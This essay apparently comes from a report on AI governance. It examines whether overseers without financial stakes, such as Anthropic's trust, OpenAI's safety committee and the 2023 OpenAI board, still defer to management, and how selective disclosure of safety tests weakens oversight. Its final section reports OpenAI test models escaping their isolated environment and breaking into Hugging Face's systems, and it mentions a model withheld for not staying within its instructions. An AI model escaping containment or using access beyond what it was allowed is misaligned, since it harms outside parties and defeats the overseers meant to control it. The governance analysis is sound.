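# How AI company overseers with no financial stake can still defer to management

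## Who oversees AI companies without holding shares, and what counts as capture?

The leading AI companies have set up, or agreed to, bodies whose job is to check the people who run them. An overseer here is anyone with that job, whether a trustee, an outside director, a member of a safety committee, an evaluator who tests models, or an auditor who checks whether a company keeps to its own rules. Ordinary company directors often hold stock in the firm they oversee, so they gain when its value rises. Some overseers of AI companies are financially disinterested, meaning that they own no shares and no other claim whose value rises and falls with the company's.

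A new AI model may be both profitable and dangerous to release, and a person who stands to share the profit is a poor judge of the danger. An overseer with no financial stake should judge it better, but how much better is uncertain, because people can come to share an executive's point of view without owning shares in the company. Scholars of government regulation have argued for half a century about a version of this problem, which they call capture.

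### The overseers and their powers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. As Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, its five trustees held a special class of stock, Class T, which let them elect and remove some of the company's directors, rising to a majority within four years. The arrangements were "designed to insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic" and to leave them independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. Anthropic argued that corporate law makes directors answer to stockholders, while the worst effects of AI could fall on people who have no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the damage. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. By the time the company's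 shares began trading in November 2026, the Trust's one Class T share elected four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

This power is large but indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, citing the share prospectus, that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. The seven co-founders also keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The trustees advise the board and the executives on critical decisions. If neither follows the advice, the trustees can replace directors, who can in turn replace the chief executive.

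A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI's business. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee with much more direct power over products. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI committed to having its leadership brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and to letting the committee delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes the committee as a four-person panel led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements under which they let OpenAI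 restructure in 2025.

Outside evaluators have the least formal power of these overseers. They get access to a model, measure what it can do or try to make it misbehave, and report what they find. OpenAI's 2024 announcement listed collaborations with independent safety organisations, the American and British AI Safety Institutes and Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it didn't describe any right for them to stop a release. Auditors have a narrower job, which is to compare what a company did with what it promised. Both kinds of work may grow. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to submit its models to external evaluation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

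### Capture, deference and plain agreement

*Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume edited by Carpenter and Moss, defines capture as a process that repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Kwak (2014) quotes this definition in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of the same book. People often use the word more loosely, for any oversight that disappoints them. Carpenter and Moss's *Introduction* remarks that observers seemed to find capture everywhere after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and a run of oil spills and mine explosions.

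That definition needs two changes to fit people who oversee a single company. The first is to replace the public interest, which is notoriously hard to define, with the overseer's own duty, which is usually stated. Anthropic's trustees must ensure that the company balances its stockholders' returns against its effects on everyone else, and OpenAI's committee must decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The second change is to drop the requirement of intent, since an overseer can end up doing what the executives want without anyone having planned it. Capture then means a lasting tendency to decide as management wishes when the evidence and the overseer's duty support a different decision.

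Deference is broader than capture and often more innocent. Overseers defer when they accept management's judgement in place of their own, and everyone who sits on a committee does this to some extent. A trustee who cannot repeat three months of laboratory tests accepts the scientists' interpretation of them. That is justified if the scientists know more, have a good record, and would probably show some sign of being wrong if they were. Overseers also sometimes agree with executives without deferring, because they have worked through the evidence themselves and it supports the same conclusion.

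We can largely tell these cases apart by asking whether the decision would change if management's preference changed but the evidence stayed the same. Suppose a safety committee reviews a model's test results and the engineers' assessment that the risk of misuse is tolerable, then approves the launch, as the executives want. Now suppose the results and assessment were the same, but the executives preferred to wait until spring because their data centres were full. A committee that had agreed on the merits would still judge the model safe enough to release. So would a committee that had deferred to the engineers with good reason, because their estimate of the risk would be the same. A captured committee would follow the executives' new preference and find grounds for caution.

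The test should treat engineers' assessments as fixed evidence only if somebody has checked them. Assessments can drift towards what executives want, and a committee that accepts a drifting assessment will follow management too, even if its members are honest. One changed decision also does not amount to capture. Many releases must be close calls, and an overseer who gives management the benefit of the doubt on those has shown only a leaning. Kwak allows for degrees, from strong capture, in which regulation harms the public, to weak capture, in which it still does some good but less than it should.

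### Why a record of approvals settles so little

Outsiders can't observe what an overseer would have done under different circumstances. They have to infer it from what the overseer did, and usually they see only that the company released a model.

Kwak opens his chapter with a case in which a regulator's decision doesn't reveal whether it was captured. In 1992 a California resident, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the suit, the federal agency that supervised the bank proposed a rule classing late fees as "interest". Under federal law, this meant that only South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, could restrict them. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency and the bank won. The rule looks like a product of capture, but Kwak concedes one could also argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper, or that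 the agency had reached its conclusion just by reading the statute. Capture, honest agreement and deference to the bank's lawyers would all have produced the same rule.

Approvals of AI models are even harder to interpret, because management chooses which models to submit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that executives submit only models their own staff have already cleared, so an independent committee would approve 95% of them and a captured committee would approve all of them. An outsider who initially thinks the two kinds of committee are equally likely then sees ten approvals in a row. An independent committee would produce that run about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a captured one always would, so the outsider's estimate that the committee is captured rises from 50% to only about 63%. Thirty straight approvals would raise it to about 82%, or to only about 57% if an independent committee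 would approve 99% of the models.

A strong overseer can also approve every request it receives. Executives who expect a refusal don't ask, or they fix the problem before the meeting, so a committee they fear might never have to say no.

Kolter told O'Brien that his committee can request delays until OpenAI has put particular safeguards in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said did not stay within the scope of its instructions reliably enough. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the public, and CBS News mentioned no committee in its report. The committee may have insisted on the decision, endorsed it, or heard about it afterwards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode,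 told O'Brien in 2025 that OpenAI's safety commitments could turn out to be a very big deal or just words on paper, and that nobody yet knew which. The public evidence about the committee still does not seem to settle the question.

### Two kinds of independence

People call an overseer independent in two senses that are easy to confuse. One is independence from commercial success, which means the overseer gains nothing when the company's earnings or valuation rise. The other is independence from management, which means the overseer is able and willing to decide against the executives.

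An investor's representative on the board can be independent of management while still having a financial interest in the company. When Anthropic created the Trust, it also created a board seat for its later investors to fill. A director in that seat represents people who want the shares to rise, and may therefore be quite willing to overrule a chief executive who is wasting their money.

Conversely, an overseer can have no financial stake and still not be independent of management. Altman sat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee until 2024 while he was chief executive, so he could not have been independent of management regardless of what he owned. An executive who gave away all his shares on joining such a committee would no longer have a financial link to the company's commercial success, but he would still be reviewing his own work. To a lesser degree, the same problem applies to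 an outsider without shares whom the chief executive picks and can remove at will.

Anthropic's own wording has moved about on this. The 2023 statement treated insulation from financial interest and sufficient independence as two separate aims. In its 2026 announcement that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the Trust, Anthropic called the trustees independent of the company's management and investors, and then gave three supporting facts: they hold no equity, they take no share of the profits, and they receive pay only for their time and service. All three are about money. They are good evidence of independence from commercial success, and they leave independence from management almost untouched. (The announcement adds that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company, which does bear on it, in both directions.)

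Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the Trust for Anthropic, state openly in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its internal rules aim at "a degree of independence for the Trustees and a close working relationship" with the company. There is good reason to want closeness, since trustees who never speak to the executives would know very little. The lawyers also describe a broad right for trustees to request company information, with some exceptions. They wanted trustees to have no financial stake in the company, but only a degree of independence from its management.

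Trustees act through directors, who may have a financial stake even if the trustees do not. Companies often pay directors in stock, as Anthropic noted in 2023 when it explained how corporate boards normally work.

### From material reward to shared beliefs

The belief that removing financial interests prevents capture comes from a respected line of economics. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of why regulators serve the industries they regulate. As Kwak summarises this tradition, a few firms with a great deal at stake can organise and win favourable policy, while millions of customers who each lose a little cannot. The firms need not bribe anyone, because an agency may depend on them for its funds, or an official may hope for a better-paid job in the industry. In each case the regulator acts out of material self-interest, so the natural remedy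 is to remove that interest. Appointing a trustee who holds no shares comes close to doing this.

Later writers argued that regulators can come to serve an industry, as Stigler described, without being rewarded for it. Engstrom (2013) contrasts Stigler's classic account with a newer one in which an industry gets its way through the "creeping colonization of ideas", as its regulators come to think as it does. Kwak calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they identify with, look up to or know socially, while sincerely believing that they serve the public. He quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz on how officials who spend their time with bankers come to think that "what's good for Wall Street is good for America".

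Such beliefs are hard to deal with because some of them are true. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its public benefit and its commercial success usually go together, since safety research needs frontier models and frontier models need revenue. A trustee might accept that after careful thought or absorb it over several years of pleasant meetings, and would vote the same way in either case. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a post on The Baseline Scenario, the blog he wrote with Simon Johnson, Kwak recalled that the hard part of the work had been telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology".

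In Wendy Wagner's account, capture can happen without any change in the overseer's beliefs. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency makes rules on pollution and toxic substances. American law requires an agency to consider everything that anyone submits, but doesn't limit the length of submissions. Well-funded companies therefore send letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions in quantities that overstretched staff can barely read. Public-interest groups run out of money and expertise and drop out, and the rule tilts towards those still taking part. Wagner calls this information capture, and she stresses that it can happen when officials are determined to resist, and even when the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

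It is uncertain how much of this applies to a trustee or a safety committee. Wagner's agency had a legal duty to work through every submission, which a trustee does not have. Kwak's bank regulators could look forward to well-paid jobs in banking, so their conduct cannot show how overseers behave without that financial incentive. He also says that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) again conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to produce them. He still takes the idea seriously for a practical reason. A system that guards only against material self-interest results in a process "protected from bribery but not from the other influences" that an interested party can bring to bear.

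A ban on shareholding is that kind of guard. Even when no money is involved, including salaries, grants and donor ties, five other factors can lead an overseer to defer to management: the information that management supplies, the power to choose and remove overseers, social ties and a shared mission, the overseer's own reputation, and a lack of time and staff.

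## What happened in 2023 when OpenAI directors without shares dismissed the chief executive?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Three of the four directors behind the decision owned no part of the company. By the following Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were due to leave the board. Much more is known about this dispute than about any other between an AI company's management and overseers without shares, because Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, later sued the company, and directors and executives testified under oath in the case.

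### The six directors

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees held equity in the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's directors had no duty to earn them a return. Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a security research centre at Georgetown University. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that its independent directors held no equity.

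The insiders' holdings became public at the trial in 2026. Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026), and he also owned part of Altman's family fund and shares in two start-ups that Altman had backed. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion, as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported. Both stakes must have been worth far less in 2023, when OpenAI's valuation was a small fraction of what it later became. Altman has said publicly that he holds no stake in OpenAI (Quartz, 2026), but Musk's lawyers pointed to his interests in companies that do business with it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) listed these as the payments firm Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion.

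| Director | Position | Stake in OpenAI | Part in the dismissal | Seat after the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None | For | Kept |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | None | For | Left |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown | None | For | Left |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | About $7 billion in 2026 | For | Left |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Almost $30 billion in 2026 | Lost his seat | None |
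| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None, by his own account | Lost his job and seat | None until March 2024 |

The outsiders held three of the six votes, so they needed an insider's vote for a majority. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In October 2025 testimony, reproduced in a LessWrong post titled *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened when several other directors left in quick succession.

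### What the directors say they did not know

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial live, reported that she said this had not surprised her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) describes the launch as one example of a wider pattern of secrecy that she laid out for the jury. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of any communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence calls for caution, but on this point it matches Toner's. In fairness to management,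 OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and hardly anyone foresaw how big it would become.

Toner also said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in his name to start quickly and always meant the arrangement to be temporary. Toner added that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

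The dispute over safety processes that came up most at the trial concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, and OpenAI's internal deployment safety board. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Musk's side. Assuming for the sake of argument that the claim was true, he said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported.

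McCauley's complaint was broader. She told the court that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman also allegedly misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner had recently published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever recalled the paper as praising Anthropic. He thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and for a time he supported her removal.

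A few weeks before the dismissal, Sutskever had taken the other side in a dispute about one of the directors he then joined in dismissing Altman. He had also been talking to the three outside directors about Altman. They asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the outside directors, using a form of disappearing email. Sutskever testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

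The memo gave the directors a great deal of information, but Sutskever knew hardly any of it firsthand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati also passed on another executive's claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, and Sutskever did not check it with that executive or with Altman. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel. In the memo, Sutskever suggested people the board might want to talk to, but he recalled no discussion among the directors about talking to them. In 2025 he said that secondhand knowledge can be useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

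### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

In its announcement on 17 November, the board gave one reason for dismissing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. The board said Brockman would stay at the company, but he resigned the same day.

Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, but they were furious. McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". At a meeting with the board, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that it could be consistent. She may have been legally right, since the nonprofit's duty was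 to humanity and not to the survival of its subsidiary, but her reply can't have reassured anyone whose job was at stake.

Over the weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were far more open to it, especially Toner. The proposal failed within days because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

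*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, records that the board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI earlier that year, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. It also told the rest of the staff that it would have jobs for them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and told the court in 2026 that he had not wanted the company to be destroyed.

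The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and a new board of three took over: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published soon afterwards, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

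The directors still won some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board, which had no executives on it for more than three months, and the settlement led to an outside review of what had happened.

### The review and the trial

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 but never published the full report. WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but had rushed, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that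 his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board declared its full confidence in Altman, restored his board seat and elected three new directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation.

Parts of the summary favour the old directors. WilmerHale judged that their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) recorded Taylor telling reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith. The finding about product safety also contradicts Toner less than it first appears to. She complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, about safety among other things, but she did not claim that they had found a dangerous product. WilmerHale also found a loss of trust.

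The review's weakness is that Taylor and Summers, who commissioned it, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. A finding that he deserved dismissal would have undone that settlement. They may still have been fair, and Sutskever, who had more reason than most to object, said he knew of no grounds to doubt their independence. But outsiders have only a summary of the review, so they cannot check whether the evidence supports its conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

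Musk's lawsuit could have settled some of this. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he alleged that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by building a profit-making business on it. He asked the court to order more than $130 billion paid to the nonprofit, remove both men and undo the company's restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that its mission had not changed, that a nonprofit board still governed it, and that Musk was trying to sabotage a competitor to his own AI company. Altman told the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The witnesses included Zico Kolter, whose committee now reviews OpenAI's releases.

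On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal. In Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*, the New York lawyer James Rubinowitz complained that the jury "never reached a single question this trial was supposed to answer". It made no finding on whether Altman had misled his board. That leaves sworn testimony, nearly all of it from people with something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticised decision of their careers, Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Sutskever still held his shares and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

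### Did having no shares make the directors independent?

The three outside directors did not defer to Altman, whether or not he had been candid. They dismissed him, which is the most important decision a board can make about a chief executive, and held out for days against nearly the whole company. Their resistance shows that having no financial stake does not always lead to capture, and that directors without one can withstand a famous founder's influence.

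It's harder to show that having no shares made them resist. Sutskever had a very large stake and also voted for the dismissal. When asked, he said he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend. He changed sides within days, which fits a fear of losing a fortune but fits equally well with his own explanation that he did not want the company he had helped to found to fall apart. If Brockman is counted as voting against his own removal, one shareholder voted each way, so the votes show no clear relation between money and deference.

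A director with no shares in OpenAI can still have other commercial interests. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran Poe, a service on which people could build chatbots using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had just launched a rival feature. Search Engine Journal reported that observers at the time speculated about whether this had influenced D'Angelo, but no evidence has emerged that it did.

Toner and McCauley knew from late 2022 that management was willing to launch a major product without telling them, but the board didn't dismiss Altman until a year later. They may have spent that year gathering evidence or trying gentler remedies, or they may have been deferring. Their resistance became possible when directors friendlier to management left and an insider came forward. On the 2022 board, the same three people would have lost any vote. They would have had no reason to call one, and an outsider could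 not have distinguished them from captured directors.

### Why the staff and Microsoft could overrule the board

OpenAI's structure protected the board from shareholders, and the board was not defeated by shareholders in the ordinary sense. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of AI and the law, has the best-known explanation of the board's defeat. It builds on the theory of "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for how companies lose their social commitments. If a company avoids a profitable but polluting process, a bidder willing to pollute can offer its shareholders a higher price. Each small shareholder knows that their few shares won't decide the outcome, so they feel no responsibility for it and sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and adopt the polluting process themselves.

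OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted the obvious defence of taking power away from shareholders, but the chapter argues that they may have been "solving for the wrong variable". A young AI company needs scarce engineers and a huge amount of computing power, and it pays for them partly in equity because it cannot pay for everything in cash. The recipients then want profits as much as any shareholder does. They can also threaten to stop the company by resigning or turning off the servers. An ordinary shareholder has no such threat, because the company carries on when one investor sells shares to another. The chapter calls these people and firms superstakeholders.

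OpenAI's employees and investors had large sums at stake. In February 2024 the company completed a deal that let employees sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution from new shares, an employee's $1 million stake at the earlier valuation would have grown to about $2.8 million. During the crisis, investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value their own holdings at zero. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers. The chapter concludes that the board had little choice but to give in or risk destroying the enterprise, though it describes this account of the directors' thinking as speculation.

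The argument is that employees had power over the board and that their equity gave them a motive to use it. The first claim is much better supported. The staff could leave together because Microsoft had promised them jobs, and their departure would have left the board with no company to oversee. They would have had the same power if they had all been on plain salaries. According to the chapter, salaried employees also prefer a stable employer, and OpenAI looked very unstable after it dismissed its chief executive on a Friday afternoon without explaining why. Many employees also admired Altman or resented the secrecy. Equity probably made the revolt larger and angrier, but nobody can say by how much.

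The directors' own mistakes are a rival explanation. They published only one sentence of reasons, although they had a 52-page memo. They had spoken to few of the people it named and had not prepared the staff or Microsoft. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A more experienced board might have interviewed the witnesses, lined up a successor the staff respected and published its evidence on the first day, which might have kept some of the 700 from signing. This explanation has some merit, but even a well-prepared board would have needed the staff to stay. The directors also acted hastily and secretly partly because they believed Altman would stop the process if he heard about it, and every extra interview would have made him more likely to find out.

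If the claim about power is right, changing how employees are paid won't be enough to protect a board. The chapter suggests granting employees more shares when the company meets safety targets, preferably as judged by an outside body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The scheme would therefore depend on the independence of the kind of overseer it is meant to protect.

A single case cannot show how often overseers without shares resist management. Nobody can compare OpenAI's board with an otherwise identical one whose outside directors held stock. The best-documented case was also likely to be one of resistance, because open conflicts produce lawsuits and depositions that quiet deference does not. These directors also had unusual help from two senior executives, Murati and Sutskever, who chose to give them most of the evidence they acted on without the chief executive's knowledge.

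## Can overseers judge what the company does not show them?

Most overseers learn about a company mainly from the people who run it, because they have no senior executive secretly sending them screenshots. The people who run the company can shape an overseer's judgement without lying or offering a reward.

### How management selects the evidence

Overseers form their opinions from information that management has already selected. Management decides what to test, and problems that nobody looks for don't get reported. It decides which results go into the written assessment, which stay in an engineer's notes, and how to describe the findings. It also decides when the assessment arrives, which may be a month before a launch or the evening before, when any further question means a delay.

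Overseers can miss information even when everyone acts in good faith. Someone has to condense three months of testing into a summary that a busy trustee can read, which means leaving most of it out, and the person who decides what to leave out usually works for the people who want to launch.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and staff run five independent tests on it. Each test comes out clean 50% of the time if the model is unsafe and 90% of the time if it is safe. An overseer sees the result of one test, picked at random, and it is clean. Out of 100 such models, 10 of the 20 unsafe ones would pass that test, and so would 72 of the 80 safe ones. So 10 of the 82 models that pass are unsafe, and she should lower her estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe to about 12%.

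Now suppose management chooses which of the five test results to show her, and shows a clean one whenever it has one. Even if the model is unsafe, five tests will produce at least one clean result about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Seeing a clean result should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 19.5%. If she saw all five results and all were clean, her estimate should fall to about 1.3%.

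| Clean results shown | Chance of danger if picked at random | Chance of danger if management picked them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| Three | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Five | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Three clean results chosen by management are only slightly stronger evidence of safety than one picked at random. The overseer can't tell from the documents how the results were chosen. Suppose she approves any model with less than a 15% chance of danger. If she mistakes a single clean result chosen by management for a random one, she will approve about 97% of unsafe models, whether or not she owns shares in the company. With a truly random result, she would approve half of them.

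The overseer can protect herself if she knows that five tests took place. If management would have shown her every clean result but shows her only one, she can infer that the other four tests failed, and the chance of danger is about 99%. Economists call this unravelling. Once an audience treats silence as bad news, anyone with moderately good news has a reason to disclose it. But this reasoning works only if she knows how many results exist and can rule out that somebody left some out just to keep the summary short.

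### Why a chief executive may tell a stricter board less

Management may tell an overseer less if she becomes more demanding. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a mathematical model of a board that both advises a chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board also becomes better able to overrule him.

In their 2005 working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira imagine a company that must choose one project. The chief executive always knows which group of projects deserves attention. With probability c, the board does not know this and depends on him to tell it. A board that knows where to look can find the best project for the shareholders. The chief executive would prefer a slightly different project, and he also places a value, b, on making the decision himself.

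In the model, the board chooses how hard to monitor the chief executive, meaning how likely it is to take the decision away from him. Its independence, I, runs from 0 to 1. A more independent board monitors harder because its members' careers depend less on him, which makes it easier for them to confront him. A better-informed board also monitors harder, because it has more to gain from imposing its choice when it knows which project is best.

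The chief executive foresees all this. He weighs the better advice against the greater risk of losing control, and he confides in the board only if

I ≤ (V − v) / (v × (b − v)).

V measures his uncertainty about the best project when the board cannot usefully advise him, and v measures the smaller uncertainty that remains after an informed board has advised him. The difference, V − v, is what the advice is worth to him. If the board's independence exceeds the cut-off, he tells it nothing. (The formula applies when b is larger than v. If he cares less about control than that, he tells any board everything.)

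For one moderate gap between the chief executive's preferences and the shareholders', V is about 0.083 and v is about 0.016. If he values control at 5 on the model's arbitrary scale, he confides in the board only if its independence is below a cut-off of about 0.85. If he values control at 10, the cut-off is about 0.42, roughly half as high.

Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, because the chief executive will tell it more. A fully independent board is best for them if he would confide even in that board, and it may still be best if he wouldn't but the board can often learn the facts elsewhere. When the board nearly always depends on him for the facts, shareholders always do best with a board he will talk to.

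The result depends on Adams and Ferreira's assumption that the board can't usefully punish the chief executive for withholding information, partly because directors who spend little time at a company may not know what to ask for. The conflict also disappears if one body advises him and another monitors him, as the two-tier boards of some European countries allow, because he can then confide in his advisers without giving his monitors information to use against him. Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be hard to test directly how much managers tell their boards.

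In this model, the directors want exactly the project that shareholders want, but the chief executive still withholds information from them because they might overrule him. Share ownership therefore does not cause the secrecy.

A safety committee may be worse placed than an ordinary board to get information from the chief executive, since its main job is to monitor. If its advice were worth nothing to him, V − v would be zero, and he would volunteer no information to a committee with any independence. A committee led by a professor of machine learning probably has useful advice to give, though. OpenAI's history also fits the theory imperfectly. Its 2022 board was friendlier to Altman than the one that dismissed him, yet Toner still learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

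### What OpenAI's committee sees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not depend entirely on the chief executive's goodwill. Besides the briefings before major releases, OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, reports on monitoring after release, and regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. All its members except Kolter also sit on the company's board.

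Other people in the company handle nearly all of this information before overseers see it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Kolter has the right to see what the company's board receives, but that doesn't include anything executives have kept from the board.

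*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the restructuring, calls the overlap between the two boards a structural conflict of interest. By then, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, were the only members of the Foundation's board who did not sit on both boards. By Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, though, the overlap may be one reason the committee hears as much as it does.

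The best evidence of how the committee uses its information is Kolter's sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Answering a question he had declined to answer a year earlier, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups who criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quoted this testimony from the trial transcript and called it encouraging.

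The committee's requests for more data are encouraging, because a committee that approved whatever it received would not have made them. They may matter more than the formal delays, since they show that members noticed gaps in what management had sent. But Kolter gave no dates or reasons and named no models. The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays it requested caused them little trouble.

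All of his examples also concern releases, when management has to bring a model to the committee. But much of the danger in AI development now arises earlier, while a company trains and tests models it may never sell.

### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the committee would not have seen it in a release review.

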